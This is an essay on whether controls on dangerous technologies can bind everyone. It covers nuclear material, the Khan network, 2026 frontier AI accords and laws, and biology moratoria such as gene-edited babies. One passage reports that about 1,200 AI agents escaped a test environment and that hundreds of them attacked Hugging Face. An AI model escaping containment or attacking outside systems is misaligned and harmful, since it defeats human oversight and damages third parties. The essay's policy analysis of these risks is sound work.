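# Can controls on a dangerous technology be enforced on everyone?

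## What it would take to enforce a control on everyone

Technology control is the attempt by governments, and sometimes by companies or professions, to limit who can make, own or use something that could do great harm. States apply it to bomb-grade uranium, nerve agents, the ingredients of illegal drugs and, more recently, advanced AI chips. The rules usually start with a few large parties, because they are easy to find and have a lot to lose. But the harm may come from a small laboratory that never heard of the rule, a group in a country that never agreed to it, or one person working at home.

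What it takes to enforce a control on everyone depends on how far the technology has spread. A technology is diffuse if many actors can use it with modest money, space and skill, as they can with synthetic drugs. Nuclear weapons are not diffuse, and understanding why helps explain what enforcement needs for other technologies.

### The actors a control must reach

Actors differ in what they need and in what they leave behind for a seller, an inspector or an intelligence service to notice.

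| Actor | Knowledge and skill | Materials, equipment and money | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading firms and state programmes | Large specialist teams with much unwritten know-how | Big budgets, purpose-built sites, long supply contracts | Permits, payrolls, power use, publications, staff who talk |
| Small laboratories | A few trained people and published methods | Standard equipment and catalogue supplies, modest funding | Orders, leases, safety paperwork |
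| Unknown groups abroad | Anything from amateurs to state-trained experts | Money from a state, from crime or from donors; goods bought through middlemen | Shipments and payments through third countries |
| Individuals at home | One person's training plus public information | Savings, consumer or second-hand equipment | Small purchases, online activity, remarks to acquaintances |

The rows overlap. A group abroad may run a laboratory as good as a leading firm's, and the person at home may have a day job at such a laboratory.

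Researchers disagree about which of these actors to worry about most. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some future invention could let individuals cause mass destruction. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, attributes most of the biological risk to the many people with few resources who would use biological weapons if they could get them. By contrast, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls it a myth that home and community biology could equip bioterrorists. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson, who complain that attention to the lone attacker leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

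Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a simple model to compare the biological risk from many weak actors with the risk from a few powerful ones. They treated an attack as a chain of steps that an actor must complete, and assumed that powerful actors are rarer but more likely to succeed at each step. In the model, when the chain is long, a successful attack is more likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the greater risk. In an invented example, a strong actor has a 90% chance of passing each step and a weak one has a 50% chance. Over ten steps, the strong actor succeeds in 35% of attempts and the weak one in 0.1%, so a hundred weak actors are still less dangerous than one strong one. Over two steps, the figures are 81% and 25%, so a handful of weak actors is more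 dangerous than one strong one. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many hard steps technology will remove.

### Four tools, and two ways to judge them

An agreement is a promise to refrain from an activity, report it or admit inspectors, and it binds only those who make it. Under supply controls, sellers refuse or limit certain sales or check their customers. These controls can restrict people who never made a promise, but only if they have to buy what they need. Detection means finding the activity, for instance through inspections, satellite images or informants. Punishment requires both detection and a court or government with power over the offender.

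Supply control is strongest at a choke point, which is a supply, machine or service that nearly every user needs and few firms provide. Its usual weakness is displacement, in which the controlled activity moves to another supplier, method or country. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime openly described this problem in *Making drug control 'fit for purpose'* (2008). Success against opium in China pushed production to the Golden Triangle of South-East Asia, and later success in Thailand pushed it on to Myanmar. Suppliers and users also switched to less tightly controlled drugs, and drug makers switched to less tightly controlled precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs.

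Displacement is rarely complete, though. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made a particular crime harder to commit in a particular setting. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, summarising the review, reports displacement in 26% of the instances where evaluators looked for it and a spread of the benefits in 27%. Where displacement occurred, the review found that it was smaller on average than the gain. The finding applies best to casual violators, because a government that wants a bomb is more persistent than a thief, who often gives up when he meets a better lock.

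Whether partial success counts as success depends on whether the goal is to prevent every violation or only to reduce or delay violations. UNODC reported that by 2008, 96% of countries had joined the main drug treaty of 1961, and fewer than 5% of the world's adults used an illegal drug in a given year, compared with about 30% who used tobacco. The agency's director called the problem contained but not solved, since the treaties aim to restrict these drugs to medicine and science. He was assessing his own system, and the comparison with tobacco doesn't show what drug use would have been without controls. Still, a reduction is worth having when each violation does limited harm, but it may not be enough when a single violation could kill millions.

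### The chance of at least one disaster

Suppose that N actors could each cause a disaster, and that each has the same chance p of doing so in a given year, independently of the rest. One actor gets through the year without a disaster with probability 1 − p. All of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one disaster in the year is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten actors each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing harm with a dangerous technology, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 1%. With 10,000 actors at 0.01% each, that chance rises to about 63%, even though each actor is ten times safer. A control that removed 90% of these actors would still leave 1,000, with a combined risk of about 10% a year.

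This control does not prevent disaster completely, because the chance of at least one within ten years is still about 63%. But it greatly reduces and delays the risk, which would otherwise reach that level in one year, and people can use the extra years to build defences. To bring the yearly risk back to the small group's 1%, the control would have to remove 99 in every 100 actors.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies the same formula to disasters that end a technical civilisation. When p is small, the median wait for the first one is about 0.7 / (N × p) years. To estimate N for biotechnology, Sotos searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and found about 180,000 people who had published five or more papers on genetic techniques in eight years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a median wait of 3.8 years if each of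 them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing such a disaster. This figure is uncertain because the count is a proxy for people who might exploit a technique that nobody has yet described, the one-in-a-million chance is a guess, and publishing on genetics is very different from making and delivering a weapon that could end a civilisation.

Real actors do not carry equal risk, and a few can account for most of the total. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, 2,755 actors, each with a yearly risk of one in a million, give a median wait of 251 years. Raising one of them to 15% cuts the median to 4.2 years. Unequal risk also changes what a control achieves, because the people who comply are often the least dangerous. Suppose the most dangerous tenth of the 10,000 actors carries half of the total risk and evades the control. Removing the other nine-tenths then leaves a yearly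 chance of about 39%, compared with 10% if all actors carried equal risk.

Actors are not independent when they copy one another or rely on the same source. They then tend to succeed or fail together, so a year with at least one disaster is less likely than the formula gives, and a year with several disasters is more likely. Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. If p is equally likely to be zero or 0.02% for all 10,000 actors, the average is still 0.01%, but the chance of at least one disaster is 43% instead of 63%.

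A control can also lower p without removing anybody. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) gave an example in which two capable terrorist groups produced a 29% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. Halving both their chance of getting a weapon or its material and their chance of turning what they got into a working weapon lowered the risk to 8%. Bunn offered the inputs as one plausible set, at a time when informed estimates of the risk ran from 1% to 50%, so the relative drop is more useful than the percentages themselves.

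### Nuclear weapons: a strong choke point

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technology where one step stops nearly everyone. That step is obtaining fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Acquiring the necessary knowledge turned out to be much easier, as the US government has known since the 1960s.

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the analysts' term for the next, unidentified state to get the bomb. The aim was to find out what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could do with unclassified technology, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified record, the participants were David Dobson, David Pipkorn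 and later Robert Selden, all physicists with recent doctorates. They could read only open literature, though they had help from the laboratory's computers. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing so that its members' facial expressions could not give them hints.

After about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. Dobson recalled learning, after the final briefing at Livermore, that the explosion would have been comparable in size to the one at Hiroshima.

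The experiment tested only design, because nobody built the weapon. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have designed it and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The three also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not known.

Plutonium was the main expense in the project's cost estimate. A reactor and processing plants would have cost about $60 million in the money of the day, plus about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Three people could produce the design, but producing the material required an industrial site that is expensive and hard to hide. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) also call the production of fissile material the most difficult step in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Sotos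 therefore estimated that only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, even though weapon designs are comparatively well known. Much of the interest in controlling AI chips comes from the hope that they offer a similar choke point.

### The Khan network and the limits of supplier controls

The strongest challenge to this choke point came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. The Dispatch (2021) recounts that in the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch company tied to URENCO, the European uranium enrichment consortium, and stole drawings of its gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He then led Pakistan's effort to buy the parts abroad, and weak European and Japanese export controls made this easier.

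Those controls targeted sales of whole plants. Albright told a committee of the US Congress in *Nuclear Black Markets* that Khan saw he could buy a plant in pieces. Many of the pieces had ordinary industrial uses, and trading companies could give the seller a false but believable account of where the parts were going. Centrifuge parts also had too many suppliers to form a choke point. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that one of Khan's main suppliers claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies. It also cites a finding that many industrialists expected a competitor to make any sale they refused.

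From the 1980s Khan used his buying network to sell to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The Arms Control Association describes him by then as less a single supplier than a broker. Pakistan's own export rules hardly constrained him because, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear security, he had little or no government oversight. Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) describes how a factory in Malaysia machined many of the parts and a hub in Dubai forwarded them. In October 2003 American and Italian authorities took five containers of these parts, the factory's fourth shipment, off the ship BBC China in the Italian port of Taranto. Supplier controls had not stopped the trade, but intelligence services detected it because they had informants inside the network by then.

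The Institute for Science and International Security faulted the supplier arrangements, which were informal and made decisions by consensus. A South African diplomat whom Albright cites estimated that the network reached 30 to 40 countries, few of which had prosecuted anyone.

The controls did achieve something. Libya paid heavily, and much of what it bought barely left the packing crates. RUSI points to missing expertise, weak state capacity and goods so poor that Khan had to send replacements. Black-market buyers can get machines more easily than the skill to run them, and that delayed Libya by years. Iran, which had received drawings and samples in the late 1980s, went on to develop at least ten centrifuge models of its own.

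In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concludes from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods, and that a secret programme is very hard to detect. If so, the choke point has been weakening for states for decades, though terrorist cells and individuals at home are still far from being able to enrich uranium. Kemp added in an interview with MIT News that most countries able to build weapons have not done so, and credited their economic and security ties and the norm against nuclear arms. These are reasons for a government to keep an agreement, but they matter much less to a group that has no such ties to lose.

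## Agreements among the leading AI companies

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. If agreements can bind anyone, they should be able to bind these companies. In 2026 their employees and chief executives made several attempts to slow frontier AI or at least supervise it.

| Attempt | Parties bound | Commitment | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
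| Employees' letter, July | None | None | Nobody | None |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Outside evaluators working inside the company | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
| White House accord, September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | Company staff, a board committee and an outside auditor | No legal penalty |
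| Amodei's second essay, November | Anthropic | A training delay and a trial waiting period | Anthropic and its evaluators | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's proposal, November | None yet | Limits with no agreed level | Not specified | Not specified |

### From a staff letter to a White House accord

In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) counts it among the earlier calls for shared limits. The letter bound no company because employees cannot commit their employers.

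An incident at OpenAI in the same month made the idea more urgent. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited the incident in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He also cited recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he believed had drastically sped up progress since the summer.

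Amodei proposed three steps, none of which would halt AI development. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, work inside it with an employee's access to check whether it follows its own safety rules. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested limiting the computing power used for training, the kind of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

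Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators were to have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, who work for a state that can punish the bank, AI evaluators can only report what they find.

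Evaluators have also received less access than promised. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies let evaluators in but withhold some access to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A contract of that size gives an evaluator a reason to keep its client happy.

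On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump called it "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court. The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies can comply while testing for different things.

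The accord sets no limit on speed. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news commentary, counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Even if the count is right, Google broke no promise, though the head of its AI laboratory had endorsed a slowdown in September.

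### The November proposals

Amodei did not think voluntary promises were enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argued that one company backing out of its commitments could endanger the public. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law for Congress to pass.

It would oblige frontier companies to assess the risks of models they train or use internally, as well as those they sell. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and evaluators would work inside each company. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a new, more capable model to help develop later ones. Amodei compared this wait to a control rod in a reactor, because it would keep the loop of AI building AI from running faster than people can study each new model. The government could also block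 training or use of a model if its capabilities passed set limits without matching progress in safety. This power is the main difference from everything the companies had signed before, since a company in breach would lose its model.

Anthropic took some steps without waiting for the law. It moved the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help with research on that model's successors. This is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

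Whether Congress will pass such a law is uncertain. The Democrats won both houses in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find them eager to act on AI but undecided on how. In October, safety advocates objected that a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company agreed to rewrite the bill. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

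OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argued that without shared standards the more careful companies fall behind. In September, it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

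OpenAI suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight on average, its perplexity is 8, and a better model has a lower number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Constantin adds that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

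### Talks between the United States and China

Amodei described several levels of agreement with China. The easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. The next would be testing before release, followed by a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists a full pause as the fourth and highest level. Amodei said any agreement must be either fully verifiable or so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's military survival. Verification is difficult because a data centre that trains a new model looks much like one that answers users' questions.

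The two governments have not yet reached the first level. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline can help after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't restrict what anyone trains. Axios reported at the time that the two sides had also agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue, with another exchange due by November. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei praised the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation but mentioned no other agreement.

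Neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while blocking its access to advanced chips and foreign data centres.

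### The developers outside

The gaps in the accord begin in the room where the companies signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. Beyond them are developers that took no part in any of these commitments:

- Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. No one can recall a model once people have copied it.
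- Mistral, in France, also publishes open-weight models. European law covers it, but the White House accord does not.
- Cohere, in Canada, develops models for businesses and publicly opposes a slowdown that the leading companies arrange among themselves.
- The Institute of Foundation Models develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates.

Many smaller firms and research groups have not been asked to sign anything. A law can bind companies that refuse to make promises, which is the reason Amodei gave for preferring regulation. But existing laws deliberately exclude most developers.

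The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. California's SB 53 has a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two state laws as measures on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful models.

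These cut-offs rest on the assumption that dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models. If this holds, a regulator can concentrate on a few rich companies and spare start-ups the cost of lawyers and audits. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it proposed a federal law, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains. The law would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn $500 million in AI revenue or spend $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test can cover state-funded laboratories, which may have little revenue.

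A fixed threshold becomes less accurate as technology improves, because it can cover more harmless models and miss more dangerous ones. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, complained in October that 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", meaning that ordinary companies will be able to afford such training runs. His post was relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic expects the opposite problem, since better methods will probably reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model. If the amount fell by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in about two years. Anthropic's remedy is to review the criteria every year and move towards tests of what a model can do.

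### How far the outsiders trail

An agreement among the leading AI companies protects the public only as long as other developers remain behind. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. It measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed model's score on an index that combines results from many tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

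The second figure is more relevant to the danger an agreement should prevent. A general index can overstate the ability of a model trained to do well on well-known tests. Both figures describe the best open-weight models, and most outsiders are further behind. David Bellamy, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, estimated in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that the institute's model trails OpenAI's and Anthropic's best by about six months, although he was judging his own institute's work. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei estimates American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China.

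These lags are shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain for safety research. If the leaders stopped completely and the outsiders carried on at their usual pace, any new capability would be delayed by the length of the lag, which is about four to seven months on the two institutes' figures. A delay of a year or more would require the outsiders to slow down too.

### Do outsiders catch up or slow down?

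The answer depends on how much the outsiders learn from the leaders. If they learn nothing from them, the arithmetic is simple. Let L be their lag in months, and let the leaders slow to a fraction s of their former pace. The outsiders then gain 1 − s months of progress on the leaders every month, and draw level after

L / (1 − s) months.

If the leaders go at half speed, a four-month lag disappears in eight months and a seven-month lag in 14. A single six-week delay, like Anthropic's, would cut a four-month lag to about two and a half months.

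But outsiders do learn from the leaders. They read their papers, and some use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Suppose that a share f of the outsiders' progress depends on the leaders and slows along with them. The time to draw level becomes

L / ((1 − f)(1 − s)) months.

If the leading companies go at half speed and the outsiders don't slow down, the outsiders close a four-month lag in eight months. If the outsiders slow down half as much as the leaders, closing it takes 16 months. If they slow down as much as the leaders, they never catch up.

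Nobody has a good measurement of f. It can't be inferred from the existing lags, because a steady lag could be expected whether followers copy the leaders or develop models independently but started later. The value of f would probably also change during a pause. Outsiders could still copy the models that the leaders had already released, so they would probably approach the old frontier quickly and slow down near it, where there is nothing left to copy. Thezvi similarly doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier much further on their own. If he is right, a pause by the leaders would delay new capabilities by more than the lag, but outsiders would still obtain the existing ones.

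Outsiders might also speed up on purpose. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and how uncertain it is that there is a prize at all. Under different conditions, both players pause, both race, or the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to take advantage. In the model, this last case ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but restricting its chips does not have the same effect. Export controls, which Amodei relies on heavily to keep China behind, could still gain time by slowing the laggard down. If the model is right, the incident hotline could matter more than it seems, because evidence of accidents might convince the laggard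 that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought.

### Objections from smaller firms and from antitrust law

Smaller companies fear that a slowdown would protect the leaders. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few laboratories with the most computing power and money. Bellamy expects that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model will dominate the market. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and argues that the industry should not police itself.

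This objection is strong against a rule that binds every company, because it would freeze their relative positions. It is much weaker against a rule that binds only the leaders, because the others could narrow the gap. Critics who warn about Chinese competition assume the second kind of rule, so their complaint and this objection cannot both be right about the same rule. The usual answer to smaller firms' concerns is to exempt them, as the legal cut-offs do. But each exemption leaves another developer free to build what the leaders have agreed to delay.

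A rule that applies only to the leading companies can still favour them if smaller companies lose their exemptions too soon. A growing start-up that comes close to the threshold has to pay for audits and evaluators just as it begins to compete seriously. Anthropic's two financial tests reduce this problem, but they don't help a mid-sized competitor that has just passed them.

Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including plain agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI as a limit on output, and that a good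 safety argument would probably not make it legal.

The firm cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. If AI companies agreed on their own to slow down, a court could reject their safety argument for the same reason. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged deal of this kind, claiming it would slow improvements to the subscriptions they pay for.

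A company can avoid the antitrust problem by acting alone, as Anthropic did with its evaluators and its training delay, because a decision by one company is not an agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company did not need an antitrust exemption to start work on safety. Competitors can also fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable, which Holland & Knight considers much easier to defend than a joint promise to slow down. An existing law on joint research partly protects such work.

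None of these options allows companies to agree on a common pace, which Amodei's second step requires. He wants the government to mediate such an agreement or waive the antitrust rules. A statute imposing the same waiting period on every frontier company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. It would also bind American companies that never wanted to slow down, but it would do little about developers in China or below the threshold.

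## Moratoria among biologists: gene-edited babies and mirror bacteria

Biologists have more practice than AI companies at agreeing to limit their own work. Several times they have asked one another to stop a line of research before any law required it. Such a moratorium relies on journals, employers, colleagues and above all funders to enforce it, so it can do little to stop people who don't need their support.

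### Asilomar and the power of the grant

In the early 1970s researchers learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Some of them feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and by most accounts they did. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with a scheme that required tighter containment for riskier experiments.

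The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the scheme into guidelines in 1976. ORF Middle East also credits the conference with influencing the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. An institution that took NIH grants had to follow the guidelines in all its recombinant-DNA work or risk losing the grants. Companies that took no grants were free to ignore the guidelines, though many complied anyway. A few towns passed ordinances that bound everyone inside their limits, but bills in Congress to cover private firms failed.

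Even a grant holder could break the rules once. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow cells of two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. NIH withdrew some of his funding, and he resigned as head of his department. The penalty hurt him because his career depended on grants, but it came after the experiment.

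### The babies nobody stopped

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics already had a safe way to keep a father's infection from his children, so the medical benefit was small. The risk was considerable because, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), the editing could have caused dangerous mutations elsewhere in the girls' DNA, which they could pass on to their own children.

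In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had already called it irresponsible to make gene-edited babies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Chinese health regulations from 2003 also forbade fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy. But the organisers could not enforce their statement, and the regulations carried no specific criminal penalty and depended on hospitals to notice violations. Chinese investigators later found that He Jiankui had forged the ethics approval, and some medical staff did not know what the project involved.

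Several foreign scientists knew or strongly suspected what He Jiankui was doing. Michael Deem, who had supervised his doctorate at Rice University in Texas, said he was present when some of the parents gave consent. Matthew Porteus of Stanford University heard of the plan months before the births and told He Jiankui that it was reckless. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email and asked not to be kept informed.

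None of the people who knew of He Jiankui's plan stopped him. They had no duty to report it, and it was not obvious whom they should tell, since an American professor has no standing with a Chinese health ministry. Some had heard about the plan in confidence. Others seem to have assumed that a sharp warning from a respected colleague would be enough, as it usually is in a profession where reputation matters. But He Jiankui expected the announcement to make his reputation, and he published a set of ethical principles for embryo editing that same week.

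It was the state that punished He Jiankui. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, fined him three million yuan and jailed him for three years. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The court had to use a general medical offence because China had no law against implanting an edited embryo. China has since made this a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

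Nobody has publicly confirmed another birth from a CRISPR-edited embryo since the third child from He Jiankui's experiment, born in 2019. The norm against such births and He's prison sentence probably contributed, but so did the technique's poor safety record, and nobody can separate these causes. Other births could also have been kept secret. The public learned of the experiment's first two children, who were twins, because a reporter found the trial's registration and because He Jiankui wanted credit.

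### Embryo editing moves to start-ups

In the United States the main barrier is again a condition on money, but unlike NIH's, it also binds people who have never taken a federal grant. Since 2015 Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to spend any of its budget on considering trials that involve edited embryos, and a company needs the agency's permission to run such a trial.

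It does not cover work in a dish. Another rule, from the 1990s, bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos, so the field depends on private investors, who are not bound by grant conditions. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as start-ups that were considering pregnancies with edited embryos in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics, which tests gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by families with inherited diseases. At its launch, the company promised to do only research, to work only in the United States, and to operate under an independent ethics board.

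Tie told NPR that she hopes to gather enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. That is a lawful way to challenge a rule, unlike forging an ethics form. Still, Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, worries that the company is going too fast and that a mistake would set back the whole field. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the law is loosest.

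There are early hints of such a move. According to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, which relays reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Independent, Preventive has considered doing early research in countries with looser rules, possibly the United Arab Emirates. The company has raised $30 million from backers including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its results before it considers a trial. If he or a competitor decided to implant embryos abroad, the FDA could do nothing about a resulting pregnancy.

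### A warning before the invention

Mirror bacteria don't exist, and the biologists who worry about them want to prevent anyone from creating them. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution cannot produce one, because it would have to flip thousands of molecules at once, but a laboratory might one day build one from scratch.

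According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the book *Regenesis*, by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, presented mirror life as safely contained because it would not interact with ordinary life. In December 2024, Church and 37 other scientists argued in the journal *Science* that this lack of interaction would make mirror bacteria dangerous (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*).

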